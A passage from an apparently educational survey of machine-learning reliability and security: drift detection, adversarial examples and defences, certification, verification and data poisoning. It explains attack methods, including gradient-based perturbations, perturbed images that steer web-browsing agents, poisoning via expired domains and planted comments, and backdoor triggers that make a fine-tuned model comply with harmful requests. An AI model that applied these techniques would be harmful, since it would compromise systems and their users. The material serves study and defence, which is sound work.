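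*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. The network classified 84% of the new aerial photographs correctly, so even if every error passed the softmax check, at least 81% of the photographs that passed were classified correctly. Rejecting those photographs as unfamiliar would have discarded mostly correct predictions.

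The softmax score also does better by this standard. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a model is unsure about familiar photographs that show several objects, but the model is more likely to be wrong about these photographs, so sending them to a person is sensible. The example of the dogs is a failure by either standard. The results of *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, are too. Every unsupervised detector had a median ROC area within 0.01 of chance, and the detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between abstaining at random and abstaining on the right cases.

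### Testing a stream of inputs

A score that is unreliable for a single input can still be useful when averaged over many. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, an ROC area of 0.773 puts the centres about one standard deviation apart. The average of 16 scores varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the same gap is more than four standard deviations of the average. When Almansour and Tonguz compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs with reference images, larger windows generally made detection more reliable. However, the system has to wait for each window to fill, and it can easily miss one unfamiliar image among 63 familiar ones.

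Comparisons like this are two-sample tests. The test measures the difference between a reference sample and a recent one, then calculates the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. It raises an alarm if that probability is below a threshold such as 5%.

A common measure in industry is the population stability index (PSI). If category j has share p_j in the reference sample and q_j in the recent one,

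PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) · ln(p_j / q_j)

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) describes how to turn the population stability index (PSI) into a statistical test for drift. For samples of n and m records, the test statistic is PSI × nm/(n + m). With two categories and no real change, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

If the share of a hospital's patients who are over 75 rises from 30% to 31%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.00047 regardless of the number of patients, but the test statistic grows with sample size.

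| Patients in each sample | Statistic | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | No |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | No |
| 100,000 | 23.6 | Yes |

If a model is wrong for 2% of younger patients and 12% of older ones, an increase in the share of older patients from 30% to 31% raises its error rate from 5.0% to 5.1%. A test that raises an alarm about this change is correct, because the population has changed, but nobody needs to act on it. No two months have exactly the same mix of patients, so a test with enough records will almost always raise an alarm.

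Many companies use fixed limits instead and treat a PSI below 0.10 as a small change and one of 0.25 or more as a reason to act. These limits prevent alarms over small changes in large samples, but they don't account for how much the PSI varies by chance in small ones. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, using a limit of 0.2. Batches of 50 records set off an alarm every day, batches of 200 on fewer than two days, and batches of 300 or more on none. With ten categories and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18.

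Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily runs. Testing 14 independent inputs separately gives a 51% chance of at least one each day. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests corrects for this but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh writes that this correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. *What Changed?* (2026) instead uses a test that stays valid however often the operator checks it. Its guarantee lasts only until the next alarm, when the test restarts.

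Ba also calculates how much the PSI varies when a real change has occurred. An operator can use this to work out how many records it takes to detect a change of a chosen size. To choose the size, the operator still needs to know how much the change affects accuracy.

### Disagreement as a sign of falling accuracy

Measuring accuracy directly requires labels, which may arrive weeks later or never. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses disagreement between models. If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs, the training data are not enough to determine which answers are right.

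In the D3M method, the network's last layer learns a bell curve for each logit instead of a single value. The average prediction is the model's answer, and random draws from the curves give alternative answers. Before deployment, the developers take a batch of familiar inputs that they kept out of training and draw many sets of alternative answers. They measure the share of the batch on which each set disagrees with the model, and record the largest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal. In use, the system measures the largest disagreement on a batch of new inputs in the same way, and raises an alarm if it is in, say, the top 10% of the recorded values. D3M does not need the training data after deployment, which helps if the data contain patients' records.

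The theory assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed. If the model family also contains the true rule, a fall in accuracy always comes with more disagreement, because the true rule fits the training data and now differs from the model more often. More disagreement does not prove a fall in accuracy, however, since either of two disagreeing rules may be the wrong one. The paper's condition under which it would be proof can never be met, because it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice an upper limit on the distance between the old and new inputs, and disagreement can never rise by more than that distance.

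In practice the method often works. The table shows how often three methods detected a known fall in accuracy using 50 unlabelled inputs. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that retrains models during use.

| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Two-sample test using a classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |

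D3M's result on heart records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. Its main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms than the alternatives on hospital data from after 2018, where a model that predicted deaths lost little or no accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on adults up to 52 and tested it on older patients, accuracy clearly fell and every method detected the drop.

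### Population changes and pipeline faults

D3M raises an alarm but does not estimate the new accuracy or find the cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) attempt both in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. In one example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Alternatively, the software may have failed to match customers to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case their risk of leaving has not changed.

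A real change in behaviour and a recording fault can produce identical data, but they require different methods of estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Reweighting old labelled records to match the new inputs suits a real change in behaviour. For a recording fault, a better fit is optimal transport, which pairs new records with old ones and carries over the labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

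| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight old records | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old records with known outcomes. If the pipeline's logs show that matching failed for half of the customers, they put zeros in the listening fields of a random half of the old records. They then reweight the records using only inputs that the fault did not affect, such as age and country. Finally, they run the model and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much accuracy a repair would restore.

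This assumes that engineers have identified the faults and that the unaffected inputs capture how the population has changed. It also assumes that customers with similar values for those inputs behave as they did before. In tests with simulated faults in real data, the combined method usually had the smallest error. For example, when subscriber data were missing, its estimate of the F1 score was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. On loan defaults, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

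A simulation of twelve weeks at the music service also showed that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. A less conspicuous error in payment types mattered most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance, which occurred as the share of customers who left nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not find the cause. If it was a concept shift, no method that relies on inputs alone could have detected it.

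Labelling a small random sample avoids these assumptions. If the true error rate has risen to 10%, an estimate from 200 labelled cases will usually be within about four percentage points of it. The method requires paying experts to label the cases, and it does not help when the outcome has not happened yet.

### What to do after an alarm

If an input looks suspicious, the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. But when unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the inputs it rejects may be familiar ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector passes 95% of the familiar inputs and 83% of the unfamiliar ones, as the softmax score did with the aerial photographs. It rejects 495 familiar inputs and 17 unfamiliar ones. Reviewers would find an unfamiliar input in about one case in thirty, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop paying attention. A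 person also needs time to understand the case, and there may not be enough when the system is driving a car in traffic.

When the whole input stream has changed, an operator can fall back on a simpler system or restrict what the model does. The operator can do either immediately, but the service is worse for everyone until someone restores the full system. Retraining can restore accuracy after a real change in the population, but it requires new labels and tests. If the cause is a broken pipeline, the remedy is to repair the data rather than retrain the model.

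Detectors that adapt on their own save labour, but they can learn to flag familiar inputs by mistake. Some keep a list of the strangest recent inputs and compare new inputs with it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that when a batch contains only familiar inputs, the rarest of them can end up on the list, and the detector then starts to flag similar inputs. The paper proposes a statistical test that limits the expected share of additions that are wrong.

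### Detectors in safety cases

The developer of an autonomous vehicle or aircraft system writes a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Engineers call this environment the operational design domain, and its definition might include the roads a car may use and the heaviest rain it may drive in. As Hodge and colleagues explain, the safety case no longer applies once the system leaves this domain, so developers add detectors that signal when this happens. An alarm may alert a human operator or trigger a fallback. If the environment has changed permanently, the developer may have to retrain both the model and the detector and revise the safety case.

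The domain a system is designed for can differ from the range of inputs its model can handle. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain and a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have been trained on too few examples of the rare sign to recognise it. Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating "unfamiliar" as "unsafe", since a system can cope with a new situation and fail in an ordinary one.

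Work on aircraft that land by camera tries to take this into account. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts Guérin and colleagues' standard, under which a good monitor predicts the model's errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). For the internal part, the paper proposes discarding a prediction if the features the model normally relies on are absent. This would catch a confident answer with no basis in the image, but an image that produced the right features without showing a runway could still pass, as the dogs passed for cats.

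Hodge and colleagues recommend giving detectors measurable targets, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that developers can measure false alarms on familiar data but can't reliably measure the detection rate, because that would take a representative sample of everything outside the domain, which nobody has.

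Simple checks for known conditions are easier to quantify. In the paper's hypothetical example, a driving component is approved only for Germany, and half of all uses outside its scope happen abroad. A location check that detects 99% of those would catch 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. The safety case can include that figure even if it assumes that a learned detector catches none of the rest.

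## Inputs altered to cause errors

The intruder who silenced the hospital's alarm had to change a creatinine value from 300 to 3.4, because the score has only a few inputs. An image classifier has so many inputs that an attacker can cause an error by changing each one by an amount too small to notice, producing an altered image called an adversarial example.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. The weights have an average size of 0.001, and some are positive and some negative. The attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by ε = 0.01 and lowers every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Every change now pushes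 the score in the same direction, so with mean weight size m and n inputs the score rises by

ε · m · n = 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5

That is enough to move a score from −0.75 to 0.75, and the model's probability from 32% to 68%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.001, the typical combined effect of random changes is 0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.004, almost 400 times smaller than the effect of changes chosen by an attacker. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail when an attacker alters the image.

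*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets out this argument and tests it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

### Attacks on neural networks

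A neural network has no single weight for each input, but an attacker can use its gradient instead. Training calculates how the loss L changes with each parameter. The same calculation shows how L changes with each input, and a one-step attack moves every input in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow and colleagues used this step to make a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The step is the best possible attack on a linear model with two classes, but a network's gradient changes as the input moves. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any input that has moved more than ε from its original value.

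Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, but attackers can create adversarial examples without them. They can train a substitute model and attack that, because an adversarial example for one model often works on another. They can also send the target model altered inputs and watch how its answers change. According to NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025), recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

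### Excess linearity or real features

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable to altered inputs because they are too linear. Developers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so small changes to an input add up as they do in a linear model.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim on networks of ReLU units, which are exactly linear within each of many regions. If the claim were strictly true, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the claim. A looser version could still be true, because a network's slopes may change little from one region to the next, and the success of one-step attacks suggests that this is often the case.

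Linearity also leaves something unexplained. It shows how small changes can add up, but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that these patterns are genuinely predictive. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be some measurement of the image, scaled to average zero. The feature f is useful if

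average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of [min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, and an attacker can then reverse the ones that are not.

To test this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to any person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

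| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a fixed category for each original one | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, every dog was labelled "cat", so a network that learned the visible shape of dogs from this set would call real dogs cats. The visible features could only lower the network's accuracy, yet it was right more than four times as often as chance. The small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained separately on similar photographs can learn the same patterns.

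The experiment shows that such features exist, but not that they account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain nothing another network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, since truly useful features should be enough for learning good representations of images. The two main explanations are compatible, because hidden but predictive patterns would explain where the sensitive directions come from, and near-linearity would explain why a single step along them changes the output so much.

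### Adversarial training

If ordinary training rewards fragile features, the obvious remedy is to change what it rewards. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)], with every |δ_i| ≤ ε

For each training example, the algorithm searches for the change δ that raises the loss most (the inner maximum). It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed example, which keeps its correct label, and repeats. If the search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual.

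In the linear model, the worst change moves the score towards the wrong class by exactly ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which was 1.5 in the example above. Training therefore shrinks the weights of inputs that contribute little.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training to reduce their digit-recognition network's error rate under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% and 90%, because random changes are seldom close to the worst case.

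The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, dating from 2018 to 2024, with undefended ones. Their robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model classified 75.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when the attacks could change every colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Undefended networks score close to zero on this test.

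On unaltered photographs, the same model was right 93.6% of the time and made about thirteen times as many errors as the best undefended model, which was right 99.5% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the two models' different network designs. The last column of the table compares models only with undefended ones of exactly the same design.

| Photographs and largest change | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, same design |
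|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Even these robust accuracies may be too high, because a stronger attack could find errors that AutoAttack missed.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable in some simplified problems. For example, suppose one input equals the label y (1 or −1) in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of a hundred other inputs equals 0.3y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging these hundred inputs reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so a model that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker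 who can change every input by 0.6 can move the average from about 0.3y to about −0.3y, which makes the model wrong 99.9% of the time. A model that uses only the first input is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.6 is too small to flip that input's sign. No model can achieve both 99.9% accuracy without the attack and 90% accuracy under it.

Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own simplified setting. But they also describe closely related problems in which a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, which adversarial training finds but ordinary training does not. Classifying photographs may be such a problem, since people recognise dogs reliably and a 3% change in brightness does not confuse them. On an easy task, adversarial training need not reduce ordinary accuracy. It lowered Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary error rate on digits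 from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Bunzel's figures measure the accuracy lost with existing defences, so they cannot establish what other methods could achieve. The loss is consistent, however. Of the 90 defended models that Bunzel could compare with an undefended model of exactly the same design, only one was more accurate than its counterpart, by 0.39 points. That model was tested on ImageNet, where the undefended models were trained with their original recipes. Better recipes exist, so the real loss on ImageNet may be larger.

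### Defences that failed

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have remained effective. Many others looked effective only because their designers had tested them with attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before it enters the network. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide an attack. But a change from 0.54 to 0.56 still turns 0.5 into 0.6, and the network is as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then apply the resulting changes to the input of the complete system. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that seven of nine recently published defences depended on hiding the gradient in a similar way. They broke six of the seven completely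 and one partially.

NIST lists similar results. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each. Later work found that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly, so detectors of unfamiliar inputs are not an easy solution.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack to make such tests routine. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that they re-examined more than 50 defended models and found that published figures often overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The same paper describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across attacks, robust accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve, because a model trained against one kind of change can remain vulnerable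 to another.

A defender needs a certified bound to rule out every successful attack of a stated size, because other attacks may succeed even if one has failed.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee concerns changes measured by their L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a noisy copy gets the top answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

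R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does most damage if the boundary between the answers is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and in that case the probability of the top answer falls to

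Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. With the numbers above, a change of size 0.5 lowers it from 99% to 91%, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the majority can flip. Since the worst case can occur, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

More noise allows a larger radius but also obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level (σ) for each radius.

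| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is right and provably stays the same within the radius.

These radii are small for a large picture. A change with an L2 size of 1.0 can move one colour value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each out of 255. A radius of 1.16 allows a change of only 0.003 per value, less than one step, when spread evenly over 150,528 values. The attack on the linear model at the start of this section changed each value by 0.01, which gives an L2 size of 3.9, so the guarantee would not cover it.

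The guarantee also does not cover natural changes in the inputs, or changes that are small to a person but large in L2 size, such as turning the picture slightly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other noise distributions that protect regions of a different shape, and several negative results for smoothing. A certified answer can also be wrong, since the theorem shows only that the answer is stable.

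The system can only estimate p from samples, so the guarantee also depends on a statistical confidence limit. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 1.37 when σ = 0.5. Certifying a larger radius with the same σ and confidence level would take more copies, and the classifier has to process each one.

### Formal verification

Formal verification analyzes the network's arithmetic directly, without adding noise. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as every picture within a distance ε of a given one, and a program tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for all of them.

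Take a network with two inputs that can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two ReLU units:

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and k = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The score is 0.3 − h − k, and the answer is correct if the score is positive. A simple method tracks the range of each unit separately. Both h and k lie between 0 and 0.2, so this method shows only that the score is at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which does not prove the answer correct. But h and k cannot both be positive, because k is zero when x₁ ≥ x₂ and h is zero when x₁ < x₂. If the program checks these two cases separately, the score is at least 0.1 in each, which proves the answer correct.

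Each unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 40 such units could produce about a trillion cases. The best programs run on graphics processors and calculate tighter ranges, which make most splits into separate cases unnecessary.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well such programs now perform. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A property is disproved when the program finds an input that violates it.

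| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only one pixel, which probably fixes the sign of most of the network's units, while others allow changes to the whole picture. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, and two of them classify more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no program proved any of their properties. Vision transformers, the design behind many current image models, are also difficult to verify. The two in the competition that classify photographs have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their makers simplified them to make verification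 feasible. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved more than half of their 200 properties, which allow each colour value to change by 1/255.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this also lowers their accuracy. The competition's organisers describe one such network that classifies 57.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and provably does so for 35.5% under any change of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained model has a tested robust accuracy of 75.3% for changes of the same size. The difference is due partly to errors that AutoAttack missed, partly to the weaker network, and partly to the limits of the proof methods. For another network, trained for changes of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved 60.3% of photographs safe but reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on 14.3%. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be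 as high as 75%.

A proof can also be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. One competitor, NeuralSAT, returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN returned one such result. Ladner and colleagues suggest that the competition should eventually require proofs that another program can check.

### Stickers, wigs and cropped images

An attacker who alters a physical object does not control the individual pixel values in the image, which also depend on the lighting and the camera's distance and angle. In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues found that printed adversarial examples of the time mostly stopped working when the camera moved, and suggested that they might pose little danger to moving vehicles. However, attackers can account for such movement by choosing the alteration that works best on average across many simulated views.

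In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

The certified bounds do not protect against stickers. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture and turns black pixels white makes a change with an L2 size of about 39, more than thirty times the certified radius of 1.16. Adversarial training that limits changes to 8/255 per colour value does not cover the sticker either.

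Eykholt and colleagues attacked a research classifier, and products can behave differently. In a 2025 study, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition of commercial cars. Some attacks always worked against a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to work the whole time the car is approaching.

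Criminals seem to prefer simpler methods. According to NIST, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. US prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs and fake driving licences to pass its face recognition as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without calculating gradients. A defence that stops only optimised changes of a few brightness steps would miss all of these attacks.

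### Models that combine images and text

Chatbots and agents that accept pictures are also vulnerable, and an altered picture can change what they write or do as well as how they classify it. NIST reports conflicting results on whether combining images with text makes models more robust. Some studies found that it does, but in others, altering the picture and the text together still caused errors.

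Chen Henry Wu and colleagues tested web-browsing agents by making imperceptible changes to a single image that took up less than 5% of a web page. The changes led agents built on the leading models of 2024 to pursue the attacker's goal in up to 67% of attempts. Attackers did not need access to those models' parameters, because they could calculate the changes using other, publicly available image models. Written instructions hidden in an image can have the same effect without this calculation, but they are a form of prompt injection.

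Attacks transfer less reliably between models when they aim to override a chatbot's safety training. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that images optimised to do this for one openly available model, or for several at once, rarely worked on others. This gives some protection to companies that keep their models' parameters secret, though a better attack could remove it. Both experiments used models about two years old, so the success rates may not hold for current ones.

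Certified bounds for such models are a long way off. The transformers that classify photographs in the verification competition have about 70,000 parameters, while the leading models have billions. Randomized smoothing works on models of any size, but it has to count how often the model gives each answer from a fixed list. It could certify a yes-or-no reply about a picture if the model were run a thousand times, but it does not directly apply to a paragraph of free text or a sequence of an agent's actions.

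## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning lets an attacker change a model's behaviour without touching the model after release. Suppose the hospital retrains its deterioration score on 10,000 real records, and an intruder adds 30 invented ones. Each invented patient has failing kidneys but stays well, and each invented record contains a ward code that no real record has. The score has a weight w for that code. During training, a record moves w by an amount proportional to

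(y − p) · t

where y is the outcome (1 for deterioration), p is the predicted probability, and t is 1 if the record contains the code and 0 if it does not. The real records all have t = 0, so they never move w. The invented records all have y = 0, so they push w down until the code outweighs the signs of kidney failure. The retrained score works normally for ordinary patients but raises no alarm for anyone whose record contains the code.

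This is a backdoor, and the code is its trigger. Adding another million real records would not remove it, because they would not change w either. A neural network does not have a separate weight for each word, so training it on clean data can weaken a backdoor. But the example shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

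The share matters more when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Take a model that predicts the average of its training labels for everyone, and suppose the poisoned labels are 50 units too high. If they make up 1% of the data, the prediction moves by 0.5 and the average squared error rises by 0.25. At 2%, the prediction moves by 1 and the error rises by 1, four times as much. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a general version. If the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, a small poisoned share ε moves the parameters from θ₀ to θ_ε, where

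θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ g

When a small fraction ε of the training data is poisoned, the model's parameters shift by about −εH⁻¹g. Here H is the Hessian, which measures how steeply the clean loss curves around its minimum, and g is the average gradient of the poisoned examples minus that of the clean ones. The loss on clean data therefore rises roughly in proportion to ε². Accidental label errors shift the parameters in the same way, but an attacker can choose examples that make g large.

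When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage scaled as a non-integer power of ε, which the smooth theory cannot produce. They suggest that rare, extreme examples are responsible. Giving these examples little weight loses real information, but giving them more weight lets in more poison. They prove this for a simplified regression problem and offer it only as a hypothesis for language models.

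Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on one question or topic. In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues showed that a single altered training image could make a classifier misclassify one chosen test image if the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The altered image had the correct label, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong.

| Aim | What changes | What an ordinary test shows |
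|---|---|---|
| General damage | Most answers get a little worse | Lower accuracy |
| Targeted error | Answers on one input or topic | Almost nothing |
| Backdoor | Answers to any input with the trigger | Nothing, unless a test case contains the trigger |

### How outsiders reach training data

Some public image collections list web addresses instead of containing the pictures, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what later users download from it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned pictures, for about $60. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that well-timed edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in the copies that developers download.

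Comment sections are a wider route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training text. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They replaced those comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools behind an open training set. The planted text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. The chance for a random page is therefore

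0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that training set. It probably overestimates what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection and moderators would remove some comments. Advertisements did not work, because the archived version of the page does not include their text.

Users can also poison a model through feedback. A spam filter that learns from "not junk" reports will also learn from spammers who report their own messages as "not junk". Chatbot developers train models on people's ratings of answers. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that dishonest raters could plant a backdoor in such a model.

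Fine-tuning sets, which developers use to adapt a pretrained model, are much smaller than pretraining sets and often come from contractors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set with 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning about 90 of them (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. An attacker can also tamper directly with a finished model file, which is a matter of software security.

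### The 250-document study

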